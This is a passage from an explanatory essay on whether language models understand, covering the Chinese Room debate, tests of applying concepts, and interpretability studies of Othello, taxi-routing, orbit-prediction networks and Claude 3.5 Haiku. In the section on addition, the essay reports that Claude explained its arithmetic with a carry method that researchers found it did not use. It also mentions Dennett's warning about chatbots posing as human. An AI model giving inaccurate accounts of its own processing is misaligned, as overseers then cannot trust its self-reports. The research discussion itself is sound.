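| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2% | 87.6% |

The first two were among the seven models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports impressive progress, but that progress doesn't answer their worry that a model might do well on such questions and still be confused.

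*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests language models on stories about what people know. In a typical story from one test set, Mary picks up a tin of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. A Llama model correctly identified whether the characters in such stories knew the relevant fact 99.4% of the time. But it was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to apply this information, for instance by predicting whether Mary would pay or complain. This is worse than chance, so the model was probably predicting what the characters would do if they knew the fact. On two other test sets the gap was small or reversed, and remedies such as worked examples recovered part of the lost accuracy. The model therefore seems able to apply this information, but not reliably.

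Stronger models fail in a narrower way. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) had models bid in auctions where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, as it is when the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Whenever GPT-5 derived the strategy formally, it bid without error. In 145 of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 derived a rule for a different auction, in which the winner pays their own bid and each of n bidders should offer (n − 1)/n of the item's value. With four bidders and an item worth $40, that means bidding $30 instead of $40. The mathematics was correct for that other auction, but a student who made this mistake would lose marks for not understanding the question.

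*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) reports a failure that sounds similar but is weaker evidence that models lack understanding. When researchers divided a set of mutually exclusive outcomes among several models, the models' probabilities seldom added up to 100%. The average discrepancy was 39% smaller with newer models. But if four people each estimated a different candidate's chance of winning an election, their estimates would seldom add up to 100% either, even though each person might understand elections well.

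Language models therefore still define concepts better than they use them, but the size of this gap depends heavily on the model and the task. The models also succeed at some tasks outside their training, which a system with no functional understanding should not be able to do.

### After Searle and Dennett

Searle died in September 2025, and some writers looking back on his work thought that events had proved him right. In *We Are All Living in Searle’s Chinese Room* (2025), the education researcher Punya Mishra calls language models "Chinese Rooms made manifest". He had once preferred Douglas Hofstadter's view that meaning can emerge from a complex enough arrangement of symbols. Philosophy Now's obituary, *John Searle*, also says that language models work without genuine understanding. If Searle's argument is sound, it applies to language models as much as to Schank's program. But their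 success can't confirm the argument, because Searle and his opponents both allowed that a machine might talk this well.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims the opposite, that language models have fatally undermined the argument. Good conversation alone could not do that, for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes Searle's narrow conclusion, that programming can't produce real understanding, from his broader one, that minds are not information-processing systems at all. Nonzero's claim is more plausible against the broader conclusion, because a machine that learns to talk by processing information makes that conclusion harder to believe, even if it doesn't affect the narrow one.

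In *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues that these models duplicate understanding rather than merely simulate it. Searle pointed out that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. A simulated calculator does give real sums, though, because adding is a matter of getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by a suitable method. Havlík and Searle disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition. Functional understanding is like addition, almost by definition, but Searle meant conscious understanding, which has not yet been shown to be like addition.

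Holger Lyre credits the models with less. In *Understanding AI* (2024), he applies several philosophical theories of meaning to them and concludes that they understand language "at least in an elementary sense", partly because he thinks a large enough body of text somehow mirrors the world. On Millikan's theory, it is less clear what the models' states would be about. Training kept whatever helped to predict the next word-piece, so a state might have the function of tracking the word "hamburger" rather than hamburgers. It would be about hamburgers only if the model predicts what people write partly by keeping track of hamburgers, which depends on what goes on inside the model.

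*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models reason, but not as people do. It points out that much human thinking is also quick and habitual, and that it would be odd to demand of a machine what most people can't do without mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues could accept most of this, since they too say that models may grasp concepts in ways that no human would. But they regard this difference as a danger, because the exams we use to judge models assume that models grasp concepts as people do.

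In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner drop the word "understanding" to avoid merely verbal disputes, and address narrower questions one at a time. For example, a model's sentence may mean something in English because it follows the way English speakers use words, even if the model has no intention of telling anyone anything. This seems the best approach, though it won't satisfy a reader who wants to know whether the model has a mind.

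In a study published in 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on Dennett's writings and asked it ten philosophical questions that he had also answered. For each question, 25 experts on his work tried to tell his answer from four by the model. They succeeded about half the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Dennett said that he would happily have signed a few of the model's best answers, and that some of the others were nonsense.

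Dennett's last warnings were about deception. In a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, he called chatbots that pass for human "counterfeit people" and proposed severe penalties for making them or passing them on. He had not come to agree with Searle, though Searle's admirers may like the word "counterfeit". Dennett thought comprehension was made up of competences, so a system could have some of them and still fall well short of a person.

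### Learning to sound as if one understands

Before language models, a sensible reply in Chinese was excellent evidence that whoever gave it knew Chinese, because hardly anything without understanding could produce one. Similarly, if a visitor from another planet who had never read a human book raised the puzzle of the inverted spectrum, we would have good reason to think that she had experiences. A language model, however, has been trained on Locke's version of the puzzle and thousands of discussions of it. A model that predicts text well will produce such remarks at the right moments whether or not it experiences anything, so they are hardly any evidence that it does.

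A language model is in the position of Moody's single zombie among people with minds. When a system has learned from human behaviour and benefits from matching it, the usual signs of a mind stop being reliable, which the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the gaming problem. A model's statement that it understands, or that it doesn't, is mostly evidence about its training.

The problem is much less serious for functional understanding. If a model finds a fault that nobody has seen before in a new program, how it learned to do so doesn't matter. The only danger here is that the task may be less new than it looks, and testers can guard against that. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from competitions held after the models' training had ended. Testers can also change a familiar task so that the familiar answer is wrong. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base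 9, where one counts 7, 8, 10, the answer is 100. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 was far better at sums in base 10 than in base 9. That model is long out of date, but the method still works, because someone who understands addition can carry at nine as well as at ten.

Testers can also judge a model's actions instead of its words. Fluent writing doesn't help a model if its auction bid is too high or its burger lands on the floor instead of in the pan. Checking whether a model's definitions, examples and verdicts agree with one another has a similar advantage, since imitating each kind of text separately doesn't guarantee that they will be consistent.

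None of these tests checks for conscious understanding. In 2017, Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed one that might. Engineers would keep an AI from learning what people say about consciousness, then see whether it came up with ideas such as a mind leaving its body. Applying this to a language model would mean removing every reference to inner life from its training text, which would rule out nearly all novels and most letters. Even if the model then came up with the idea of an inverted spectrum, Flanagan and Polger could still suggest that two faults in its wiring had produced it.

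## What has been found inside language models?

Block held that a sensible reply is intelligent only if the right kind of process produces it, and a judge can't see that process through conversation alone. Researchers can examine it in a language model because they have access to every number the model computes. They can also stop the model partway through, change some of the numbers and let it continue. No neuroscientist has such complete access to a living brain. But the numbers aren't labeled, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

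### Reading a state and changing it

A language model works in layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word-piece, and the next layer computes new lists from these. Unlike the parameters, the activations depend on the input text.

Suppose for simplicity that each list has only two numbers, and that the lists average (3, 1) when the text is about Texas and (1, 4) when it is about California. If we find (2.8, 1.3) partway through a sentence, we can guess that the sentence is about Texas. A program that learns to make such guesses from labelled examples is called a probe.

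A probe that guesses correctly shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The noise of a car's engine carries information about its speed, but the car doesn't use the noise to drive. So researchers also change the activations. If we subtract (3, 1) and add (1, 4), the list becomes (0.8, 4.3). If the model then names the state capital as "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", the numbers were affecting its answer. A careful experimenter also tries a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance might alter what a model writes.

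### A board it never saw

The first clear case came from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps against another disc of the player's own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. A player must therefore know the current colour of every disc, which may have changed many times, to know which moves are legal.

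In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-2-style network on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play. The researchers didn't give the network the board, the disc colours or the rules, so it wasn't told, for example, that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The network hadn't just memorised games. When the researchers trained a new network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

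They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, or roughly one per board. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when applied to an untrained network, so the low error rate depended on what the trained network had learned.

Next they changed the activations until the probe's reading of one disc changed, then checked which moves the network predicted. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, counting both illegal moves included and legal ones missed, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. When the researchers created boards that could never arise in a real game, the average was 0.06. The network can't have memorized the right moves for an impossible board, so it must have been using the board to find them.

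The successful probes were fairly complicated. Simpler ones, which only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white, and simple probes work well when they are trained to detect that. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the experiments to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

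Other work suggests that such networks represent the board less completely than this implies. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained networks to output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. They had learned "enough of" the board to predict moves, which is all their original training rewarded. They had also learned something more general, because networks that had first learned to predict moves did better on the new task of saying which colour had more discs. They were right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for networks without that training.

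Vafa and colleagues also cite jylin04 and colleagues, who studied an Othello network in 2024 and found a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each cover a few situations. Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics for arithmetic the same year. Such a collection of rules can still keep track of a board, just as the puzzling formulas in the Markov brain kept track of a falling block.

### Texas, a rabbit and 36 + 59

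Othello networks are tiny and trained only on Othello. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, had released in October 2024. Individual units in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers traced how the features influenced one another, then tested their conclusions by changing activations in the original model.

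Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had used Texas as an intermediate step, although it never wrote the word. It also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, and both routes contributed to the answer.

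More surprisingly, Claude sometimes plans a rhyme before starting the line, even though it writes one word-piece at a time. To follow a line ending in "grab it", it wrote that somebody's hunger "was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some of its plans.

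To study translation, researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Most of the important features were the same in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English sentence, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. They had to make the replacement about six times as strong as normal. English seems to be a sort of default, because the shared features have stronger direct effects on English words.

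In Claude, English and Chinese share much of their machinery, whereas the man who memorises Searle's rule book has an English subsystem that can't help the Chinese one. Searle would reply that Claude doesn't understand English either, but then his contrast between the two subsystems no longer applies to it.

The model also adds differently from the way children learn at school. To add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another part uses a stored fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The model uses a small lookup table for part of this and combines the result with others, like the man in Levesque's Summation Room who uses a table for single digits. The same feature for 6 and 9 turned up in very different texts. In a list of references, it helped to predict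 that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens, but they found no sign that it had done so. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, and learned to add in a different way. This directly supports the worry that a model's reports about itself mostly reflect its training.

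A model's wrong account of how it adds isn't evidence that it can't add, because people also misreport how their minds work. In a 1977 article, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who strongly preferred the pair on the far right when choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. When asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all of them denied it. However, a schoolgirl who says she carried the 1 when adding is usually right.

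The researchers selected all of these examples from their successes. They say that their method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The results show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes works in these ways, but not how often.

### A workspace for thoughts?

A person has no conscious access to most of what goes on in her brain. She can say what she plans to cook, but not how her brain detects the edge of the table. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, so that she can report it, reason with it and act on it.

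In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They had developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a process would change if each input changed slightly. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how activations affect what the model eventually writes, averaged over many texts, and so picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". The researchers call these representations the J-space. They argue that it works much like a workspace in the brain, because its contents are available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most of the model's processing is automatic.

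The J-lens finds representations by their effect on words, so we should expect the model to be able to report them. The claim that the model also reasons with them is more interesting, because the definition doesn't guarantee it.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from outside experts the company invited, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the work. Their *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) drew on several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, and the Anthropic team changed its paper partly in response to their questions. An independent explainer, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experience.

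That conclusion seems right. A J-space would let a model use information freely, but Block's superblindsighter could do that too without any visual experience. Someone who accepts global workspace theory and thinks the model's workspace is enough like ours has a reason to call the model conscious. But the experiments on Claude can't show whether the theory is true of people.

### The taxi that lost its place

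The best-known evidence that a network can perform well with a bad model of the world concerns New York taxis. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) first explain why it isn't enough to check that a network's next move is legal. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are hardly ever full.

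Researchers trained networks on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". Some networks were trained on the shortest routes, some on nearly shortest routes and some on random wanderings. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal. But when the researchers drew the map implied by the routes of a network trained on random wanderings, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same continuations, but this network failed to treat them alike in half of the cases tested.

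Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the network's activations, with an accuracy of at least 90%. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its actual corner and adding the pattern for another corner one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from the new corner. It never did so without the change, and random patterns had this effect only 8% of the time. The network also had a kind of compass that tracked the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi kept making legal turns but seldom reached distant places.

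The network's mistakes came mostly from losing track of which intersection the taxi had reached. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the pattern for the correct intersection becomes faint and the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger. The next turn is often still legal, because intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns. If the wrong intersection allows different turns, the taxi may try to take a street that doesn't exist.

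When the researchers strengthened the pattern for the correct corner after every move, the share of ordinary test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on rides with many forced detours rose from 63% to only 72%, so errors in tracking its location may not be the network's only problem.

The good map also belongs only to networks that learned from random wanderings:

| Routes used in training | Valid routes without detours | With a 10% chance of a random detour at each turn | Intersections that researchers could identify reliably |
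|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 8% | 12.7% |
| Nearly shortest | 96% | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

So the original criticism still holds for the first two. A network trained only on efficient routes can do well with little information about what happens after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed as soon as it was forced to make unusual moves, while one trained on random games handled them almost perfectly. We would expect this from the theorems about world models, which derive a model from success in a wide range of situations.

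### Kepler without Newton

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained why with his law that the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn this law. They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

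They then trained it further to predict forces and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. For five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. However, the researchers hadn't told the models that the values were forces, and all three models are now more than a year old.

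Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own label, so the network had to learn that neighbouring intervals are close together. Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates themselves, adding random noise to make it robust. When the network received 100 earlier positions, a probe could read the size and shape of the planet's ellipse from its activations almost perfectly. When it received only the last two, a probe could read the force instead. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, and Newton's theory requires no earlier positions.

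The network that found the ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that found the forces. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say that the ellipse network fits curves without understanding what produces them. This seems too harsh, since Kepler didn't know Newton's law either, and few people would say that he understood nothing about orbits. He understood their shape but not their cause, and we can say the same of the network in the functional sense.

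### Three readings of the same evidence

A defender of Searle can accept all these results. The man in the room could compute the Othello network's activations by hand. If a researcher gave him a note telling him to subtract one list of numbers and add another, he could do that too, and he still wouldn't know that there was a game. Nothing found inside a program could refute Searle's claim that running it isn't enough for understanding, and for the same reason the taxi model's mistakes don't support his claim.

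Some of Searle's other remarks are easier to test. He said that the Chinese subsystem in the man's head has only rules about which squiggle follows which. If he meant this to describe any program that could answer in Chinese, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a counterexample, because it finds the Chinese word for "big" using states for smallness and for opposites. Searle also denied that symbols determine their own meaning, and his passer-by can read the Othello network's activations as share prices. But she can't use that reading to predict which outputs will change when a researcher alters a disc, as she could if she read them as a board. Searle could answer that a game with the same structure, played with cards on a table, would fit the activations equally well. He would be right, so the experiments narrow down what the states could be about but don't settle it.

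These experiments matter more to a functionalist, because they investigate how a system's states work together, and she thinks understanding depends on that. In 2024 she had good reason to say that none of the taxi networks knew the streets of Manhattan. Now she should say that one of them does, though it often loses track of its position. Further experiments could change her mind again about any particular network, but they couldn't refute functionalism, which is a view about what would count as understanding, not about which systems have it. Functionalists also disagree about how closely a system must resemble us inside. One who requires a close resemblance may deny that Claude understands addition, because its method is unusual, while one who agrees with Block about the Martians will accept that method.

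On Millikan's theory, content depends on history, so what a network's state represents, if anything, depends on why training kept it. Beckmann and colleagues mention two conditions that philosophers have proposed for representing the world. The relations among a system's states must match relations among things in the world, and the system must use that match. The taxi network seems to meet both conditions. But a network whose parameters had been set by accident, like Swampman, would pass all the same tests, and on Millikan's theory its states would have no content. The tests can still count against a claim about content, because if changing a state never affected the output, there would have been no reason for training to keep it.

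The origin of the training data also affects what a network's states are about. A computer generated the random Othello games without anyone placing discs on a board, so the states of the network trained on them can at most be about positions in the game. The random taxi routes came from a map of Manhattan, so the states of the network trained on those might be about the streets or about the map, much as a frog's signal might mean "fly" or "food".

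Engineers can save copies of a network throughout its training, so researchers can observe how it develops, which they can't do with the evolution of a frog's ancestors. Beckmann and colleagues examined saved copies of a smaller taxi network. They found that the network first grouped together corners that allowed the same turns, and only later learned to tell the corners in each group apart. On Millikan's theory, a state that first meant something like "north or east" may have come to mean one particular corner.
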